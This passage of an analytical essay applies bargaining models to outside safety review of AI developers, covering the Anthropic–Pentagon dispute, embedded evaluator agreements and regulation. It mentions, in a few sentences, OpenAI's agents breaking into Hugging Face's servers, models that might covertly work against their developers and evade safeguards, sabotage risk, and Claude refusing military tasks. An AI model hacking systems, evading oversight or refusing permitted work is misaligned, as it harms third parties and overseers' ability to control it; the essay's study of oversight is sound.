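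Responders who could commit asked for about half the money, or slightly more. When both sides could commit, both tended to commit to half. In the late rounds, participants received nearly all the available money, whereas without commitment, rejected offers kept wasting a significant part of it. So participants used commitment more to settle on a fair division than to exploit each other. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic models, but the commitments in the experiment never failed and everybody could see them, which removes the uncertainty behind the 2008 result. An equal split is also easy to find when dividing 12 euros, while a regulator and a developer arguing about confidentiality may not agree on what half would be.

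### Depending on the reviewer's consent

A ratifier helps a negotiator by refusing deals the negotiator would otherwise have to accept. But a reviewer has its own aims, and once a developer cannot act without its consent, the reviewer can ask for something in return. Economists call this hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that pays off only if another cooperates, and the other waits until the money is spent before naming its terms.

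Suppose a developer spends 60 on training a model that would earn it 100 if released, and its charter forbids any release without the consent of one named reviewer. After training, the developer cannot recover the 60, so the two bargain over the whole 100. An even split leaves the developer with 50, which is 10 less than it spent. If they had agreed on the reviewer's terms before training, they would have split only the net gain of 40, and the developer would have come out 20 ahead. A developer that foresees this hold-up may not train the model at all.

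A safety evaluator would probably ask for something other than money, such as more staff inside the company, access to a model that the original agreement did not cover, or changes to an unrelated safety policy. Some of these demands might be good for the public, but they would still reduce what the developer gains from its release. Rivals that had not bound themselves would face no such demands.

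The developer can reduce this danger by fixing the reviewer's powers and grounds for refusal in advance, or by arranging for a second reviewer that can take over. If switching to the second reviewer would cause a delay worth 10, the developer's disagreement payoff with the first is 90, and under Nash's rule the first reviewer can extract only 5. Having a backup requires several organizations with the skill to judge a frontier model, and the developer must be free to choose among them. That freedom weakens the commitment, because the developer can look for a lenient reviewer.

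The number of parties who must consent also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare, before each vote, that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. The declarations bind only with some probability. When a proposal needs everyone's approval, an equilibrium with waste always exists, and equilibria without waste exist only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. When a majority or a supermajority can decide, no equilibrium involves waste. A developer that gave each of four assessors a veto would risk waste that it could avoid with a panel voting by majority, where the others could outvote a member who asked for too much.

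Even a reviewer that doesn't want to exploit its position may have to apply a rule that no longer fits the facts. Suppose a charter requires 20 business days of outside testing before every release, and the developer discovers that a model already in use helps people break into computer systems. The repaired version is also a release, so it must go through the same testing. Meanwhile, the developer must either leave the faulty model in service for about a month or withdraw it from customers who depend on it. Those customers can demand compensation, and the developer cannot offer them the repaired model until the testing ends.

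An exception for emergencies would solve this, but someone has to decide what counts as an emergency. If the developer decides, customers will press it to call their deadline an emergency, and it can no longer tell them it has no choice. If the reviewer decides, the developer depends on the reviewer's goodwill when delay would hurt it most. A court or an arbitrator would be more neutral but probably too slow for an emergency. The written policy described earlier, which Anthropic revised before it had to keep its promise about safety level 4, avoids this problem but binds the company very little.

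No publicly known arrangement lets an outside reviewer block a leading AI developer's release, and for now evaluators depend on developers more than developers depend on them. Full hold-up is therefore a risk of future arrangements, such as a licensing law or a charter with a real veto. A milder form is already possible. Once a developer has told its customers that independent evaluators work inside it, an evaluator that resigned in protest would do it some harm, and both know this when they discuss access.

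### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer may also commit to refusing a party that can punish it. The clearest recent test is the conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic wrote two limits into its terms of use without input from an outside reviewer, and it could have removed them at any time. The case shows what can happen to a developer that keeps a commitment, but it bears on external review only by analogy.

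Anthropic's limits ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the Pentagon wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes". Claude was already running on classified military systems. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, asked Anthropic to remove the limits, and the company refused, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian daily Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

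In March the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Adevărul reports that this ended the company's military contracts and barred the department's other contractors from using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI agreed to supply the department in Anthropic's place.

The department made the two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that the department had violated the First Amendment by acting "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin also considered Anthropic's products no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation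 "unlawful retaliation".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the court's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also pointed to occasions when the model had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority read the statute as not requiring the government to show that a supplier means harm.

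The judges also disagreed with their colleague in California about motive. They accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but they held that the department was reacting to the failed contract talks. This is the most important part of the ruling for a developer considering a binding commitment. If it stands, the First Amendment offers little protection to a company that the government punishes for refusing its terms, as long as the government can say it acted because of the refusal and not the company's public statements.

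On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had become public by early December 2026, and the designation remained in force.

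On 20 November, Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the restrictions covered battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits over which the talks had failed.

### How a threat changes the bargain

The divided-surplus model helps to explain why holding firm led to such large losses. Suppose again that a deal between a developer and a government customer is worth 100, that the customer has another supplier worth 50 to it, and that the developer has no alternative. Under Nash's rule, the developer gets 25 and the customer 75. If the customer can also inflict a loss of 30 on the developer when talks fail, without losing anything itself, the developer's disagreement payoff falls to −30. An even split of the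 remaining gains then leaves the developer with 10 and the customer with 90.

A developer that has bound itself to accept nothing below 60 does much worse. The customer would get only 40 from that deal, so it takes the other supplier and carries out its threat, leaving the developer at −30. Without the commitment, the threat would only have weakened the developer's terms.

Carrying out a threat usually has a downside for the customer, and once the talks have failed it no longer brings a better deal. The Pentagon, for instance, lost contractors' access to a model they were using. A customer that punishes anyway may do so because other suppliers are watching. Judge Lin's finding about a public example fits this explanation. The D.C. Circuit's reading, that the department was protecting itself against an unreliable supplier, does not depend on that motive. The motive matters because a developer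 might reassure a customer who fears unreliability, while a customer who wants to set an example has reason to punish even a harmless refusal.

A company can be right to keep a promise even if doing so reduces its leverage. The arithmetic doesn't include what the limits themselves were worth to Anthropic. If removing them would have harmed the developer in the example by more than 40, through departing staff, lost customers and damage to its own purposes, then refusing was the better choice even at −30.

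### If an outside body had held the final say

One can imagine the same dispute with a single change: before signing any military contract, Anthropic gives an independent body the sole power to approve uses in weapons and surveillance, and neither Anthropic's managers nor its shareholders can overrule that body.

Hegseth demanded that Anthropic's managers delete two clauses, which they had the power to do. On the tied-hands view, threatening them would have gained him nothing if they had lacked that power. The department might instead have negotiated with the outside body and offered it evidence about how the military controls autonomous weapons. A body with expertise and no commercial interest might have approved some uses that Anthropic's managers would have refused for fear of their own employees.

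This answer assumes that the department wanted only Anthropic's consent. If it also wanted to discourage other suppliers from setting limits, Anthropic's inability to concede would not have protected the company. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's influence over the model as itself a risk to national security. A body outside the government with a permanent veto over military uses would be a second source of such influence, which would have given the department another reason to object. Its lawyers could argue that the veto made the supply even less dependable.

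The other answer is that the customer would have left sooner. If the department had known from the beginning that no one at Anthropic could lift the limits, it would have had less reason to build Claude into classified systems and could have turned to OpenAI before the failed winter talks. Anthropic would have lost the military revenue it earned in the meantime. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have been better or worse off overall. The department might have seen an early refusal to sign as an ordinary commercial disagreement, but by February 2026 the forces already relied on the model and the war with Iran was days away, so the refusal looked like a supplier failing them in an emergency. The D.C. Circuit cited that urgency when it excused the department for acting without the usual procedure.

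Which answer is right depends largely on the customer's alternatives. If no other model could do the job, the department would have had to deal with the outside body. OpenAI's agreement suggests that another supplier was good enough for at least some purposes. But CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which suggests that it could not replace them immediately. In May, Michael described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling. Anthropic evidently had something the government still wanted, but this did not persuade the department to accept the two limits.

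### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business and says its reputation has been harmed. It made that estimate in litigation, where a large figure helps its case, and no court has confirmed it. The effects on third parties are easier to establish. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. The firm says it is unclear how far this extends to ordinary office functions. Contractors that want to avoid that uncertainty have a reason to buy from another supplier, even for work that the designation does not cover.

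But Anthropic kept the two limits. Its court win in California removed one of the designations, and the judge found that the government had retaliated against it. Some competitors supported Anthropic in the dispute, though OpenAI still took the contract. Anthropic could also still raise money after losing military business. Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing. The shares were offered at $83 and closed at $97.17 on the first day.

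Anthropic might have raised as much, or more, if it had removed the limits in February, so none of this shows that refusing the Pentagon helped it. Investors were buying a company whose revenue comes mainly from businesses that will never ask it for an autonomous weapon, and demand for AI was rising across the industry. The share price doesn't show that refusing hurt the company either. Freedom Bunker reports that the shares traded at around $87.63 before the market opened on the morning Michael spoke, but they had already fallen a long way from the first day's high of $115.10.

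The partial success in court also adds little bargaining power. Winning a lawsuit six months after losing a customer gives a supplier relief but not better terms, and the department has shown no sign of offering any. The litigation can still change what happens to the next developer that refuses. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and rejects the designation, a government customer will find it harder to threaten a developer that cannot concede. If the panel's ruling stands, any developer that promises an outside body control over how the military may use its models will have to treat the same designation as a likely consequence.

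## The view that voluntary review does not bind

In February 2026, the same month it refused to lift its limits on military use, Anthropic loosened an older promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as Obsolete explains, required it to hold back any model it found too dangerous until it had sufficient safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also took on more reporting about its risks. The new policy relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and METR and SecureBio have since reviewed parts of those reports.

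There is a reasonable argument for such a condition. If a developer pauses while an equally capable rival carries on, it loses customers and influence, and a dangerous model may come out anyway. But the condition makes the promise much less useful in bargaining, because a customer who wants a model immediately can point to a rival's latest release and argue that the promise no longer applies. Schelling advised negotiators to look for this kind of interpretation of an opponent's commitment.

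It is unclear how much loosening its pause pledge hurt Anthropic. The company estimated that keeping the two military limits lost it billions of dollars, and loosening the pledge seems to have caused no comparable loss. Its record share sale in November still went ahead, although investors might have paid more or less had it kept the pledge. A revision also does little harm to a company's reputation if few people notice it. When Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to define safety level 4 in advance, the main version history on its website did not flag the removal, which Obsolete found discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

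Sceptics expect promises of outside review to be just as easy to revise. Days after Amodei's pledge, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its title question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The argument applies to any developer that chooses its reviewer, supplies the reviewer's resources, decides what the reviewer may see and can dismiss the reviewer. A regulator or customer who knows this has little reason to treat the review as a constraint. In Muthoo's formula, if the penalty for backing down is only 0.1 per point conceded for the developer and zero for the other side, the developer gets 52 of the 100 points instead of 50.

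### The terms agreed in autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted a team from METR. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Reviewers in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest. The arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is at an early stage.

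OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, gives the fullest description of any of them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Several of the terms concern technical records such as checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

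| Reviewer and developer | What the reviewer examines | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
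| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic will consider wider access after this review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing | Not public; the parties were still working out details in October | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
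| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run; OpenAI's announcement leaves the agreed access undefined | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models; OpenAI decides on further requests | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions, but may publish nothing on internal-only models |
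| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", undefined in public | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

None of these agreements, as publicly described, gives the reviewer power to block, so they differ mainly in how much each reviewer can see and disclose. METR has much more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so a regulator can't judge how thorough a review was from METR's name on the report.

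OpenAI's terms also fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

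thezvi welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but notes that OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires much less. A company that has made two promises of different strength can reduce the embarrassment of breaking the stronger one by pointing out that it has kept the weaker.

### Choosing, paying and dismissing the reviewer

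Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own reviewers. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, a rule that covers financial ties but not friendships. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and most of those who do probably know people who build them. A stricter rule could therefore exclude some of the reviewers best able to find problems.

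OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who works on its premises, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for refusing someone, but OpenAI decides when they apply. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what outsiders investigate, or can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms the assessors published largely support the article's description.

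Payment is less of a problem in some of these arrangements than the sceptics suggest. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. A reviewer that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that getting this access means giving something up.

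According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's assessor is still a company that OpenAI recently considered buying, and its work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives regulators little reason to change their position.

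A developer that dislikes its reviewer rarely needs to dismiss it. Transluce's agreement runs for six weeks and Apollo's for four months, so OpenAI could let them lapse, which would draw less attention than dismissing a reviewer. Transluce's announcement mentions no penalty for ending the pilot early. The two organizations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A reviewer that hopes to take part in that assessment has a reason to be cautious in its first report.

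Transluce has one protection that the sceptics leave out. It can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad result from the directors who oversee them, even if they can keep parts of it from the public. The value of this protection depends on whether the committee is willing to overrule the managers.

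### What reviewers have managed to publish

Reviewers had published unfavorable findings before anyone promised them editorial independence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, its question wording and how Anthropic interpreted the answers. This is good evidence against the claim that a reviewer chosen by the developer can only praise the developer.

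METR has also been able to judge some of the redactions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions in the public version against four criteria.

The companies kept more control over a joint exercise in the same period. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version only after that.

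On 5 November, METR published an assessment, separate from its embedded work, of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Later that month, Boise State Public Radio reported that a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Evidence of rapid acceleration is only a moderate test of METR's freedom to publish, because it supports Amodei's argument at the time that the whole industry should slow down. A finding that Anthropic's own safeguards had failed would be a harder test, and the May review came closer to that.

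The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the sceptics more. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

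OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they said they drafted, edited and redacted the report with the worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This admission is hard to dismiss because it hurts the researchers themselves. A reviewer with full publication rights may still soften a report if it expects the next developer to read it before deciding whether to allow an outside review.

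### The October dispute over publication

The negotiations over the autumn agreements show how much leverage reviewers had. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI then issued its own principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before the assessor published them.

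Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

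Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Reuters also saw a type of contract that the companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent.

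The September pledges could have given reviewers leverage by making it worse for a developer to have no reviewer. Suppose an agreement on review is worth a total of 100 to a developer and a reviewer. Before the pledge, if they fail to agree, the developer can rely on its own safety reports, which are worth 40 to it, and the reviewer gets nothing. Under Nash's rule, they agree on a split that gives the developer 70 and the reviewer 30, which the reviewer takes as access and freedom to publish. After the pledge, having no reviewer would embarrass the developer, so its payoff without a deal falls to 10. The developer now gets 55 from an agreement and the reviewer gets 45.

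This gain shrinks if the developer can turn to a laxer reviewer. If that reviewer would satisfy the public well enough to raise the developer's disagreement payoff to 30, the developer gets 65 and the stricter reviewer gets 35. Reviewers can prevent this by all insisting on the same conditions. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR added proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. OpenAI's separate agreements with four assessors, each on different terms, make shared conditions harder to maintain.

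The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Amodei's pledge came more than three weeks before Anthropic's talks moved, and in the meantime the company had signed the White House accord and was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic may also have opened with a demand it never expected to win. Reuters published its story after 8 October, so the story did not cause the change, though the prospect of publicity could have. OpenAI had made a similar pledge and ended up with narrower agreements, which suggests that a pledge alone does not decide the outcome. The account of what changed and when also comes from very few people, all unnamed.

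### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer inside a company depends on employees to tell it where to look. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, while negotiating with its future assessors. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates the first press report, in The Wall Street Journal, to 1 October. The three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

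Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who denied leaking intellectual property, said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. In an open letter, the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

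OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it dismissed the researchers because an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

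OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, though Mother Jones notes that the company described the assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed.

For a reviewer, the dismissals matter even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees have learned that they can lose their jobs over what they tell an outsider, and the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow. The November agreements address this by adding controls. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.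 Clear rules may protect employees who follow them, but they also mean that an employee who has noticed something embarrassing must raise it with the company's knowledge, which worried employees often want to avoid.

### What a partial commitment is still worth

The sceptics are right that developers can narrow or end these arrangements, but doing so exposes them to criticism. If Altman had not promised something specific, critics could not have accused OpenAI of retreating. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI evidently thought it could bear this kind of criticism. It might have offered assessors even less if Altman had promised nothing, though it was also under pressure from the White House accord and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

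The new agreements also make some refusals visible. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal. OpenAI can still withhold evidence, but readers may assume the worst about what is missing. The weakness is that readers can't tell how important the missing evidence is, so withholding a trivial detail could harm OpenAI's reputation as much as withholding the decisive fact.

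Even a small cost of backing out can matter in bargaining, because in Muthoo's formula the first increases in that cost raise a party's share the most. A voluntary commitment may therefore give a developer more leverage than the sceptics expect, provided the other party can see the cost and the promise rules out concessions the developer wants to avoid.

The least disruptive way to make voluntary review more binding would be to give reviewers independent funding, for example from a levy on all large developers or a charitable fund that no developer controls. A developer could then no longer threaten a reviewer's budget, though it could still refuse access. The funding would also have to cover computing power, which OpenAI currently provides for Transluce.

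A third party, such as a public body or a professional association, could assign reviewers from a list of qualified organizations. A developer could then not choose a lenient one, and a reviewer would not need to please the developer to get its next assignment. Economists tested random assignment combined with central payment in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. AI developers would probably object to showing their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen. The assigning body could partly meet this objection by letting a developer reject a limited number of reviewers for stated reasons.

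With insurance, a developer would pay more if it ended a review. Suppose an insurer covers a developer's liability for 20 million dollars a year if an approved reviewer has full access, and for 50 million if not. Cutting off the reviewer would cost the developer 30 million a year, whether or not the public noticed. The insurer would also want accurate reports, because it would pay for accidents caused by problems the reviewer missed. But insurers have little experience of losses caused by advanced AI, and losses from the worst accidents could exceed any sum they would cover. They might charge too little for the danger or refuse to insure it.

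A developer could also write the review into its contracts with customers and let them cancel without penalty if the reviewer lost its access. Like the house buyer who bets with many people, the developer would struggle to get them all to release it from the commitment. Smaller customers would need a simple way to learn that access had ended, such as a public notice that the reviewer has the right to issue.

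Charter terms would bind the managers most directly. A charter could require the company to get independent trustees' consent before dismissing a reviewer, reducing its access or letting its agreement expire without a replacement. The trustees would need to hear from the reviewer directly, and the managers should not be able to replace the trustees during a dispute. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already hears complaints from Transluce, so it could take on this role if the company gave it the power to keep a reviewer over the managers' objections.

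## Whether accepting review wins better terms from regulators

Unlike the other parties a developer deals with, regulators can make review compulsory. A developer that accepts review before any law requires it may therefore get nothing in return. Or it may persuade legislators that they don't need a strict law, or gain a say in the one they write. Economists studied the same choice in the 1990s, when companies were cutting pollution that no law yet limited.

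### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a stricter law might pass in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The terms the polluter will accept depend on what it expects to lose if the talks fail.

Suppose mandatory outside review would cost an AI developer 100, and there is a 40% chance that the legislature will impose it unless the developer and the regulator first agree on voluntary review. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about average outcomes, expects to lose 40 without an agreement, so it will accept voluntary review that costs it up to 40.

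How much review a developer accepts depends on who holds the bargaining power. A developer can usually provide a given amount of safety more cheaply under an agreement than under a law, because it can choose the method. Suppose the same safety would cost the developer 100 under a law and 80 under an agreement. If the regulator waits for the law, it can expect 40 percent of that safety, at an expected cost to the developer of 40. The developer could provide that much voluntarily for 32, so both sides would accept any agreement that costs it between 32 and 40. The cost would be 40 if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and 32 if the developer can. The Nash bargaining solution is the midpoint, 36.

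Now suppose the developer publicly promises some review before the talks begin, and this persuades enough legislators that the law is unnecessary. The probability of the law passing falls to 0.1. The acceptable range drops to between 8 and 10, and Nash's rule gives 9. The developer does better in the negotiation by 27, so the promise is worth making if keeping it lowers the developer's payoff by less than that. The developer gains because the regulator's threat is weaker, which raises the developer's disagreement payoff from −40 to −10.

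Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and that it is generally stricter when a law is more likely. With several firms, each is tempted to rely on the others to prevent the law, which makes an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that some firms in an industry still have a reason to join.

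The example also assumes the regulator can prevent the law. A US president can sign an agreement with developers and veto a bill, but cannot stop California from passing its own law.

### How self-regulation can forestall a law

The discussion so far has taken the probability of a law as given. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in a journal in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett derive this probability from the decisions of the law's supporters. Before they can lobby, supporters have to inform themselves, find each other and agree on a strategy. They will go to this trouble only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do.

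Suppose a review law would be worth 100 to its supporters and would cost the developer 100. A campaign costs the supporters 30 and succeeds with probability 0.4. Their expected gain is 40, so they campaign. If the developer already provides review that is worth 26 to them and costs it 26, the law would add only 74. Their expected gain falls to 29.6, which is less than the campaign costs, so they don't campaign. The developer has spent 26 to avoid an expected loss of 40.

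This works only when campaigning is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If a campaign costs more than 40, the supporters wouldn't start one anyway, so the developer needn't offer anything. If it costs 10, the developer would have to provide review worth more than 75 to stop them from campaigning, and it would rather risk the law.

In the model, companies cannot reverse their pollution cuts. Maxwell and colleagues mention several ways to make the cuts irreversible, such as building them into the production technology or selling an environmental group the right to dictate how the company operates. The second resembles a charter that gives an outside body control over releases. The six-week and four-month agreements that OpenAI signed in November are much weaker commitments, because the review could end a few months after supporters of a law gave up their campaign.

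A developer whose promise fails to prevent the campaign may end up worse off than if it had promised nothing. Under conditions that the paper specifies, voluntary cuts reduce what the law later requires, but by less than the amount volunteered. If a developer volunteers 20, for example, the mandate might fall only from 100 to 90, and the developer would have to provide 110 in total.

The paper's evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that US law did not restrict at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and states with more members of conservation groups tended to have lower releases. Because heavy pollution might itself drive people to join such groups, the economists used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions. The result supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when a law looks likely, but it is not direct evidence that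 their restraint prevented a law.

### When a working scheme helps the case for a mandate

Voluntary review could also make a law more likely. Legislators who hesitate over a mandate may doubt that there are enough qualified evaluators, or that outsiders can see a company's secrets without leaking them. A developer that has hosted evaluators for a year without a leak has answered both doubts. If this raises the probability of a law from 0.4 to 0.6, the range in the first example becomes 48 to 60, and the developer settles at 54 instead of 36.

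Amodei seems to want this effect. In his November essay, he describes Anthropic's strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and hopes to extend them to the rest of the industry. A developer that already follows such practices also has less to lose from a law requiring them. If it spends 60 of the 100 that the required review would take, the mandate adds only 40, and even a 0.6 probability of the mandate passing means an expected loss of 24.

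The same commitment to external review can help forestall a law and help it pass, because it may make the law's supporters less motivated while easing the doubts of undecided legislators. It is more likely to forestall a law that lacks supporters. When a law has many supporters and the remaining objections are practical, a successful voluntary scheme probably helps it pass.

### From company practice to state law

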